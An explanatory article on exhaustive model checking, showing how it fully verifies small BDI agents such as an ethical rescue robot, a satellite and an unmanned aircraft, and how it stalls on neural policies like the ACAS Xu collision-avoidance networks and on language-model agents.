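# Why exhaustive model checking works for BDI agents and stalls on neural and language-model agents

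## What exhaustive model checking needs

Model checking examines every state a system can reach, either to prove that the system has a stated property or to find out how the property fails. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols and distributed software. Researchers have also applied it to agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. A complete check is often possible for small agents that reason from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, even when they make ethical choices. The same kind of check soon stalls on agents built on neural networks or language models, partly because of the number of situations such an agent can meet and partly because of the form those situations take.

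Model checking dates from the early 1980s. Before then, verification meant writing a proof by hand, and a very short program could need a paper of several pages, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall in *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award paper. They replaced the proof with an automatic search, which industry now uses routinely. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how Amazon's cloud engineers used model checking on a redesign of the S3 storage service and removed several design bugs early in development.

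### A robot with three variables

Suppose a delivery robot keeps track of three yes/no facts: whether it is away from its dock, whether it carries a parcel, and whether its battery is low. A state is one complete set of answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conceivable states. The robot starts docked, empty and charged. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another, and five rules generate all of them:

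- A docked robot with a charged battery may leave the dock.
- Away from the dock, an empty robot with a charged battery may pick up a parcel.
- Away from the dock, a charged battery may run low.
- A robot away from the dock may return, and unloads any parcel on arrival.
- A docked robot with a low battery recharges.

The property is written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The most important are "always" (written □ or G) and "eventually" (◇ or F). "Always" typically expresses safety, the requirement that nothing bad happens, while "eventually" expresses liveness, the requirement that something good does. For example, the designer may want the robot to always avoid carrying a parcel on a low battery.

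The property fails even though the robot only picks up a parcel when its battery is charged. The model checker begins at the starting state, where the only possible step is to leave the dock. From the next state, the robot can pick up a parcel, run low on battery, or go back to the dock, which returns it to the starting state that the checker has already examined. After picking up a parcel, the robot can run low on battery, and this state breaks the property. The checker stops and returns the path to that state as a counterexample: leave the dock, pick up a parcel, battery runs low. Clarke and colleagues regard counterexamples as hard to overrate, and note that some people use model checking only to find them.

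If the property had held, the search would have continued until it found no new states. In this example, it would have stopped after six states, because a docked robot never holds a parcel.

An "eventually" property fails differently. "Eventually the robot picks up a parcel" is false under these rules, but no finite path can show it, because the robot might still pick one up at the next step. The counterexample has to be a loop, here a robot that leaves the dock and returns empty forever. "Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks" is true, because a robot away from its dock with a low battery has only one move left.

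### Four requirements

An exhaustive model checker keeps a list of states to explore. It repeatedly takes a state from the list, computes its successors, discards those it has already seen, tests the rest against the property and adds them to the list. It stops when the list is empty. Loops require some extra bookkeeping. Each step assumes something about the system.

The set of states has to be finite, or the search may never end. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that a run of an agent program may last forever but can pass through only finitely many different states.

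Exhaustive model checking also needs a way to compute every successor of a state. The modeller chooses what counts as one step, and an exhaustive search can still miss a bug if that choice is wrong. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) models an Amazon cloud outage in which two processes interfered while updating internet address records. The first version of the model treated applying a new address plan as a single uninterruptible action, so no interference could occur. A later version split the action into three steps (receive the plan, apply it, clean up old plans), and the fault appeared.

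The checker must then recognise states it has already visited. Otherwise, its search of the delivery robot's states would go from dock to corridor and back indefinitely. Jensen (2015) notes in *Model Checking AORTA* that Java PathFinder, a model checker that runs Java programs directly, matches states in this way to reduce the number it explores. Storing states takes memory, so some tools keep only a fingerprint of a few bits for each one. According to *The fast and the capacious*, which describes a model checker for graphics processors, such a tool cannot establish whether it has explored every state, as a proof that something never happens requires.

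Finally, exhaustive model checking needs a formal description of the inputs and the property. *Sciduction* (2012) defines a verification problem as checking whether a system satisfies a property when it runs in a given environment. For an agent, the environment is whatever its sensors or users may send it. Dennis and colleagues use the agent's program to determine which perceptions can arrive, then have the model checker try every combination of them. This requires no theory of how the real world behaves, but it produces a large state space. The property is harder to get right than it looks. Software can test a set of requirements for contradictions, but as Clarke and colleagues point out, there is no consensus on what it would mean for the set to be complete.

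### Three kinds of agent

A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans, each of which gives the actions to take for a certain goal under certain beliefs. All of these are symbols in a data structure, so a model checker for BDI programs, such as AJPF, can read the agent's state directly. The properties it checks can also refer to beliefs. Dennis and colleagues replace "□ ¬bad", meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with "□ B ¬bad", meaning that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This keeps the check finite, because it covers the agent's choices and leaves out their effects in the world. It also makes the guarantee narrower, because an agent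 with a broken sensor can satisfy the second formula and still drive into a wall.

A neural policy is a neural network that maps an observation to an action. The observation is a list of numbers, such as speeds and angles or the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, layer after layer, until it produces a score for each action. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but no single weight stands for a belief or a plan, so a specification has to be written in terms of inputs and outputs. For example, it might require that the network never selects a left turn for any observation in a certain range. It is easy to check this for one observation but hard to check it for all of them.

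A language-model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program passes the model a text, carries out any tool calls in the reply (such as searching the web or sending an email), appends the results to the text and calls the model again. The agent's state includes the entire text so far and everything the tools have changed. The search for the delivery robot ended after six states because the model checker could skip states it had already visited. A language-model agent seldom returns to an earlier state, since its text grows at each step, so the checker can seldom skip any.

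### Counting the spaces

Rough counts show how much these agents differ. *The fast and the capacious* describes GPUexplore 3.0, a tool that processes up to 144 million states a second on one graphics processor. The table uses that speed as a reference point.

| Agent | What varies | Combinations | Time at 144 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI program | 20 yes/no beliefs | 2²⁰, about a million | under a hundredth of a second |
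| Neural policy | five 32-bit inputs | 2¹⁶⁰, about 10⁴⁸ | about 3 × 10³² years |
| Language-model agent | 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁴⁹⁸⁴ years |

The largest model that the tool explored completely on a single processor had 3.7 billion states, fewer than the 4.3 billion possible values of one 32-bit number.

State-space explosion is exponential growth in the number of states as a system gains variables, components or steps. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, so ten copies of the delivery robot have up to 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Input-space explosion is the same growth in the number of inputs a system may receive. Faster hardware only partly offsets this growth. Model checkers on graphics processors can run hundreds of times faster than those on ordinary processors, according to *Evaluating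 Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025), but a 256-fold speedup offsets only eight more yes/no variables, because each one can double the number of states.

The number of states can also grow quickly in BDI-style programs. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, checked a program that controls three warehouse robots. The model had 1,799 states with one delivery goal per robot and as many as 45,743 with three. Generating it on a laptop took a minute and a half with one goal per robot and nearly seven hours with three. The mix of goals also affected the number of states. With two goals per robot, the model had 8,484 states when all six goals were the same delivery and 22,572 when each robot had one of each kind.

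All the numbers in the table are finite, because a computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits and a language model accepts a text of limited length. Clarke and colleagues report that model checkers have handled systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states, far more than 10⁴⁸, so size alone does not explain why the search stalls. Model checkers could handle those systems because circuits and protocols have a regular structure that a compact notation can capture. Neural networks mix their inputs through long chains of arithmetic, and nobody has found a comparable notation that works for them in general.

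### Sound and complete verifiers

Any method that replaces plain enumeration has to be judged by its soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, defines these terms using three possible answers, "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Soundness means that "holds" can be trusted. Completeness means that "unknown" never comes up and that "violated" can also be trusted. Usage varies a little. For instance, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines soundness to include the requirement that counterexamples be genuine.

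Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Plain enumeration of a finite model is both sound and complete, given enough memory and time.

Both words also refer to the model the verifier examines, which may differ from the system in use. Network verifiers commonly reason about idealised arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this gap to build networks that mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers.

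### The classical remedies

Symbolic representation replaces the list of states with a formula that describes them all. The six reachable states of the delivery robot are exactly those in which "the robot is away or has no parcel" is true. Model checkers usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of yes/no tests, and compute the successors of a whole set in one operation. This raised the number of states that could be checked from about a million to 10²⁰ and later past 10¹²⁰. However, memory use became harder to predict, because the size of a diagram depends on the order in which it tests the variables. Clarke and colleagues cite the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two numbers, for which the diagram is exponentially large in every order. The benchmarks in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) include single sets of states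 whose diagrams have around 2²⁵ nodes, or 320 megabytes each.

Partial-order reduction avoids checking redundant orders of independent events. If two robots recharge at separate docks, for example, it makes no difference which finishes first, so the checker follows only one order. Ten independent events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, and checking one may be enough. The technique works only for properties that do not depend on the skipped orders, and it saves little when the components interact constantly. It also allows one of the four requirements to be relaxed. "Stateless" checkers store no visited states and instead enumerate essentially different runs, which is feasible if the runs end. *GPUMC* (2025) presents a stateless checker for programs on graphics processors. The checker is sound and complete and needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

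Abstraction merges many concrete states into one. Leaving out the parcel reduces the delivery robot's model from six states to four. These four are enough to prove that a robot with a low battery eventually docks. The proof also holds for the six-state model because the abstract model is an over-approximation, which means it contains every real behaviour and possibly some that cannot occur. Clarke and colleagues state this as a theorem for properties that concern all runs. The extra behaviours can cause false alarms. For example, the four-state model gives a counterexample to the claim that the robot always comes back to its dock, in which it stays out and picks up parcels for ever. The real robot can hold only one parcel, so this cannot happen. A checker can test such a counterexample on the concrete system, restore the missing detail if the alarm was false, and try again, but each round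 makes the model bigger. If the refinement stops too early, the result is the "don't know" that *FAME* (2026) describes for neural networks, where the property is true but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

Bounded search looks only at runs of up to k steps. It writes the question as one large logical formula:

I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ (¬P(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(vₖ))

Here each v is a state. I is true when the run begins in a starting state, R is true when each step follows the rules, and the last bracket is true when the property P fails at some point in the run. A solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers can often handle very large instances. Clarke and colleagues mention a circuit with 9,510 memory elements whose formula had four million variables; the solver found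 a bug 37 steps deep in 69 seconds.

When the solver finds no fault within k steps, a longer run may still contain one. For the delivery robot, the solver finds no fault at k = 2, but at k = 3 it finds a run where the robot has the parcel and a low battery. Every state this robot can reach is within three steps of the start, so checking three steps is enough to settle any "always" property about its states. A large system also has such a limit, but computing it can be as hard as the original problem.

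## A rescue robot whose ethical choices were checked in full

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports a complete check on a robot that may have to bump into a person to stop them falling into a hole. Winfield and colleagues had already built the scenario with small, simple robots called e-pucks. One e-puck tried to reach a target while others, standing in for humans, headed towards a hole. The first robot could rescue a "human" by moving towards it, which triggered the human's built-in avoidance behaviour and turned it away from the hole. With one human, this worked every time. With two, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

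Those experiments covered only the runs that took place. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the robot's ethical component so that a model checker could determine whether the robot always picks the least harmful action available.

### Choosing the least harmful action

The component, a "consequence engine", removes the ethically worse actions from the robot's options. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its target.

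The engine follows two rules. The rule "Model Applicable Actions" simulates every action the robot could take now and attaches the predicted outcomes to it:

An′ = {⟨a, os⟩ | a ∈ A and os = model(a)}

A is the set of available actions, and os lists outcomes such as ⟨human, hole⟩, meaning that a human falls into the hole. The rule "Evaluating Outcomes" then filters A, using a harm score for each outcome and an order of precedence among those who might be harmed. In Winfield's original design, the suggested scores were 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Humans take precedence over the robot, so the engine first adds up the human scores for each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way, using the robot's scores.

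Suppose the robot has three possible moves:

| Move | Human score | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | 10 (falls) | 0 |
| Block the human | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) |
| Block the human and slide into the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision and fall) |

The engine rules out the first move on the human scores and the last on the robot scores, so the robot blocks the human and stays out of the hole. If blocking safely were impossible, the engine would choose to lose the robot, even though the combined harm would be 18 instead of 10. No benefit to the robot can make up for a worse outcome for a human. The e-pucks had used a weighted sum of several factors, which gives the same behaviour with suitable weights.

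### Running every path of the program

Dennis and colleagues checked the engine with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), part of the MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) framework. MCAPL also includes a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages in Java.

AJPF builds on Java PathFinder, a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. An ordinary virtual machine follows one path through a program, while PathFinder saves the state wherever the program could continue in several ways, for instance when it draws a random number. It follows one continuation until the path ends or reaches a state it has already explored, then returns to the saved state and tries the next. When several agents run together, AJPF also branches on which one acts next, as Jensen describes.

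With this approach, nobody has to write a separate model of the agent, which might differ from the real program. AJPF checks the agent's actual code before the agent runs it, so the check does not slow the agent down, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. The rescue robot benefited only partly, because Winfield's engine was a Python program and the 2015 proofs apply to a new Java version of it.

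AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic:

- B(ag, f): f follows from the beliefs of agent ag.
- G(ag, f): ag has the goal of making f true.
- I(ag, f): ag has that goal and has selected a plan for achieving it.
- A(ag, f): the last action to change the environment was f, by ag.
- P(f): f is true in the environment in which the agent runs, such as a simulation.

For a robot that searches rubble for survivors, one can write the property B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free), which means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. AJPF converts this formula into an automaton that follows a run and detects violations, and then explores combinations of program states and automaton states. Complicated formulas and complicated programs can therefore both enlarge the search.

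### Replacing the physical world with a grid

The original experiment took place on a real floor, where a robot can occupy infinitely many positions. AJPF needs a finite state space, so Dennis and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment faithfully. They replaced the floor with a 5 × 5 grid, with the hole in the centre and the robot and two humans starting in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot and two humans can be arranged on the 25 squares in at most 25³ = 15,625 ways, which a program can easily enumerate.

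AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because the robot cannot always save them. In some states the hole lies directly between the robot and a human who is about to fall, and the robot would drop into the hole before reaching the human.

The researchers therefore asked a narrower question. They added percepts, which are statements that the robot can perceive as true, for "this human is in danger" and "there is a safe path to this human". These had no effect on the robot's behaviour, but formulas could now refer to them. AJPF then proved the following property for human 1:

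□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

In words, if the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that human 1 is in the hole.

The same property also held for human 2, even though a robot that finds both humans in danger at once should have to abandon one of them. Whenever both humans moved towards the hole together in this grid, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so there was no safe path and the property did not apply. The robot was in that position because it always began by going to the far corner, the safe square closest to its target. It could not tell that anyone was in danger until a human had moved. Dennis and colleagues call the result an artifact and note that a random choice among equally good squares would have changed it. The proof for human 2 is correct, but it is weak evidence that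 the robot would rescue anyone in a different layout.

AJPF showed that the humans are not always safe. To find out how often they fall, the researchers exported the program's states and transitions to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls, while human 2 falls with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The physical e-puck robots had saved at least one human, and both humans, much less often. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in a single step. PRISM's results are exact for the grid but are of very little use for predicting how the physical robots behave.

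### Checking the engine without a world

For the most general result of the 2015 work, Dennis and colleagues separated the engine from the grid and gave it four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four actions together, and AJPF explored every one. For this to work, the researchers had to make the engine store its predictions and selections as beliefs, because they could not refer to them in the property language any other way.

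They proved that if the engine selects a₁ and predicts that a₁ puts a human in the hole, then it predicts the same for the other three actions. They also proved that if it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole, every alternative either does the same or leads to a human falling or colliding. These proofs hold in any environment where the engine has four actions with these outcomes. They would hold even if the engine's simulator made bad predictions, because the properties concern only how the engine uses its predictions.

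The engine also evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move now may leave the robot with only harmful moves later, as happens when the robot drives to the far corner. The language for describing engines cannot express some rules, such as one that lets a robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. The engine's programmers also have to supply the ethical priorities.

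### Turning sensor data into percepts

A 5 × 5 grid represents most environments poorly. In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues use a method that needs no grid because it tries every combination of perceptions. Their main example is a satellite that must take up a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster fails. Its sensors produce continuous data, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3. A separate component, the abstraction engine, turns the data into percepts such as "thruster x is broken", and the BDI agent reasons only with these percepts.

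To check the agent, the researchers replaced everything outside it with a program that picks a new set of percepts at random each time the agent acts. AJPF tries every possible pick, so the check covers actions that fail as well as actions that work. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that percepts change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time.

The method also checks situations that may never arise. In another example, a car with adaptive cruise control can receive four percepts: it is a safe distance from the car in front, it is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. In some of the 16 combinations, the driver accelerates and brakes at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report both, so it is debatable whether these cases are unrealistic. The check confirmed that the agent accelerates only when it believes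 the distance is safe.

If p percepts vary freely, each step has up to 2ᵖ branches, and n steps allow up to 2ᵖⁿ sequences. With the car's four percepts, ten steps allow 2⁴⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. Most of these lead to states that AJPF has already visited and can merge, but it still has to compute up to 2ᵖ successors for every new state. State explosion is therefore already a problem for BDI agents, even though everything about them is finite and explicit.

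When the satellite had two percepts and its thrusters could not fail, the check covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. With eight percepts, including failures in any of three thrusters, this rose to 16,609 states and an hour and 19 minutes. Dennis and colleagues also wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position if every broken thruster can be repaired. Spelling out that condition for all three thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time, so they allowed only one thruster to fail.

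The satellite software had already been through simulation and physical testing, but model checking exposed gaps in its plans. For example, the agent had no proper response if it aborted a manoeuvre and then learned that another thruster had broken. The researchers added plans to cover such cases.

### Ethical choices in the air

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) extended this kind of check to agents that choose between whole plans. They proved that their agent carries out the plan it believes is the most ethical one available. The agent controls an unmanned aircraft and ranks four principles from most to least serious to violate: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft and do not damage property. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe one of the scenarios,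 an emergency landing. The possible sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with people in it and a field under power lines. The model checker checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper from 2013 by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains how the agent compares plans. The agent starts with the most serious violation in each plan. If these are equally serious, it compares how many violations each plan has at that rank and then moves down the ranks. An aircraft low on fuel, for instance, rejects landing in a field of people because hitting someone has the highest rank. Landing on a road and landing under power lines both endanger important infrastructure, but landing under power lines also risks hitting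 objects on the ground, so the aircraft chooses the road.

The model checks in the 2013 study covered a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. AJPF checked a model with only 54 states, in which the intruder could appear or disappear at any point and each evasive plan could succeed or fail. The checks proved that when the agent violates a principle, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious.

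The table compares this aircraft with the satellite and with Yang and Holvoet's warehouse robots, whose model grew quickly as they received more goals.

| Program | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft meeting an intruder | intruder's presence, success of each plan | 54 | 21–25 seconds per property |
| Satellite, no failures | 2 percepts | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite, one thruster may fail | 4 percepts | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
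| Satellite, three thrusters may fail | 8 percepts | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Satellite leader, changing formations | messages from 4 satellites | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Three warehouse robots, three goals each | outcomes of actions | 45,743 | 7 hours 21 minutes |

The rows involve different properties and computers, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. AJPF is still far slower than the graphics-processor tool described earlier. It got through about three and a half states a second in its longest satellite run, while the other tool manages up to 144 million. AJPF has to execute real agent code to produce each new state, and states that require a lot of logical deduction take longer. This is why checking the satellite leader, which assigns positions to the others, took over an hour for 3,333 states.

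Translating the agent into the input language of a faster model checker speeds up checking. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took AJPF nine hours to check and SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, 65 seconds. The translation has to be faithful to the program, and they prove that theirs is. But generating the model's states is still slow. In their largest case, it took about 94% of the total time, and checking took the rest.

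The paper also describes a faster way to find errors. It splits the three-goal problem into 11 smaller ones, with one robot at a time or one goal per robot, and cuts the total time to 25 minutes. Any error it finds is a real error in the full system. But if it finds none, the full system could still contain one, so this method doesn't provide the guarantee that exhaustive checking does.

### Beliefs, facts and values

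All of these proofs cover only what an agent decides given its beliefs, and a broken sensor can make those beliefs false.

Dennis and colleagues accept this limit and argue that it is the right one. Any proof about the physical world rests on assumptions about how that world behaves. A detailed model of the world puts those assumptions in its code, where users and sometimes even the modellers may overlook them. Dennis and colleagues argue that it is better to prove what the agent does for any input and add assumptions about the world as explicit premises.

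They demonstrated this with the robot that searches for survivors, on a 3 × 3 grid. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The researchers then assumed that the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and that the human stays still. A separate logic program derived from these premises that the robot actually finds the human. The proof fails if the human can move, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

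The argument also draws on how we treat human operators. Many autonomous systems replace a pilot with an agent and leave the underlying control system largely unchanged. Engineers can already test control systems, so they need to check whether the agent decides as a good pilot would with the same information. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but argue that one can show "its actions are taken for the right reasons". Fisher similarly describes verification as checking what the system tries to do, and why.

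This is a good reply when someone can say exactly what would make a belief true. For example, engineers can test a sensor against the condition "The robot and the human are in the same square." The reply is less reassuring when a percept stands for something vague, such as a person being in danger, because the argument then depends mostly on the premise that the sensors are correct.

An agent with true beliefs and a correct program may still have the wrong values. Bremner and colleagues verified that their robot obeys Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they used as a test case without claiming that the laws are a good code of ethics. Dennis and Fisher give an example of a sensible-looking code of ethics that went wrong. They had programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.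 A fire breaks out at night, and people can find their way out only if the lights are on. The home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. But the designers had given the people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity, so the principle forbids the home from switching them on to help people escape.

The total is clearly positive, but the home refused to evacuate. Having the lights on counted as a bad consequence and was also the means of getting people out, so the principle ruled out evacuation. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the design without spotting this. They therefore recommend also checking concrete scenarios, such as whether the home evacuates in every fire, by day or night. The developers could not agree on how to repair the example when they first built the system. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards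 treating the electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

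## A collision-avoidance network with five inputs

The agents in the previous section received yes/no percepts, but a neural policy receives numbers, so a proof about it has to cover every number in a range. Researchers first did this for networks of a useful size with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives turning advice when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 small networks that needs less than 3 megabytes.

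The system uses seven measurements. The developers restricted the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation to nine values and the previous advice to five, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. The other five measurements are the inputs to every network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and produces five scores, for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

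### Why a grid of tests is not enough

Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such testing cannot rule out faults in a network, because the network's inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the tested points.

Three ReLU units are enough to hide one. Consider this function of a single input x:

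100 × [max(0, x − 0.42) − 2 max(0, x − 0.45) + max(0, x − 0.48)]

It equals zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and every later tenth, so testing at each tenth does not detect it. At x = 0.45 it equals 3, possibly enough to change which advice has the lowest score. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. With five inputs, a grid of 100 values per input has 10 billion points. Tests can only rule out errors between grid points if there is also a proven limit on how steeply the scores can change.

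### One linear program per activation pattern

Exact verification covers the gaps by checking whole regions of inputs. It relies on the fact that the ReLU function max(0, x) is made of two straight pieces. A unit is "on" when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. An activation pattern records whether each unit is on or off.

The simplest exact method works as follows:

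1. Write the input region as inequalities, and add the opposite of the property. If the network should never advise "clear", for example, require that "clear" has the lowest score.
2. Pick an activation pattern. For each unit that is on, require its input to be at least zero and its output to equal its input. For each unit that is off, require its input to be at most zero and its output to be zero.
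3. Every remaining condition is now a linear equation or inequality. Finding numbers that satisfy such a list is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.
4. If the program has a solution, that solution contains an input that violates the property. If it has none, move on to the next pattern.

If no pattern has a solution, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. But 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

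Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use the same construction to show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded. The main obstacle is therefore the on/off choices of the ReLU units, not the continuous inputs. In general the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

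### Two units by hand

Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x. The output y is the sum of their outputs, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y always stays below 1.5. There are four patterns to check for a violation:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output | Can y reach 1.5? |
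|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | y = x | no, at most 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | y = −x | no, at most 1 |
| on | on | only 0 | y = 0 | no |
| off | off | only 0 | y = 0 | no |

All four linear programs fail, so the property is proved.

Now suppose x lies between 0 and 1. The first unit's input is then never negative and the second unit's is never positive, so a verifier can fix both units in advance and solve one linear program instead of four. In a large network, each unit fixed this way halves the number of patterns left to consider.

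### How Reluplex avoids most of the patterns

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with a guess that violates some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues apply the same idea to ReLU units. They store each unit's input and output as separate variables, allow values that violate the ReLU function, and correct them later.

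They demonstrate this on the two-unit network, with x between 0 and 1, by searching for an output between 0.5 and 1. The search begins with every value at zero:

| Repair | x | First unit (in, out) | Second unit (in, out) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to its minimum | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise the first unit's output so that the sum is right | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
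| Raise the first unit's input to match its output | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise x to match that input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Set the second unit's input to −x | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Every constraint now holds, and the search has found x = 0.5 without ever having to guess whether a unit was on or off.

Repairs alone do not always solve the problem. When Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. This splitting is called "lazy" because most units never need five repairs. Reluplex also keeps tightening the upper and lower bounds on each variable, and sets a unit permanently on or off within the current case once the bounds show that its input cannot change sign. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units, or about 30, was often enough to settle all the others.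 Thirty units have at most 2³⁰ on/off patterns, about a billion, and Reluplex discards many of those early. For example, if it finds a contradiction after eight nested splits and traces it to the fifth, it undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simple properties with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Two of the general-purpose solvers solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Gurobi was quick on properties that needed no case splitting and timed out on the rest.

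### What the 2017 checks found

The researchers then checked ten properties that describe sensible advice. Each property sets a range for each of the five inputs, so it covers a five-dimensional box of input combinations (or two boxes, in one case). Property 3, for example, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft moving at about 960 feet per second or more. For every combination of inputs in these ranges, the network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

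| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
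| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
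| 10. Distant intruder, different network: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. Property 2 was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers judged this acceptable. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

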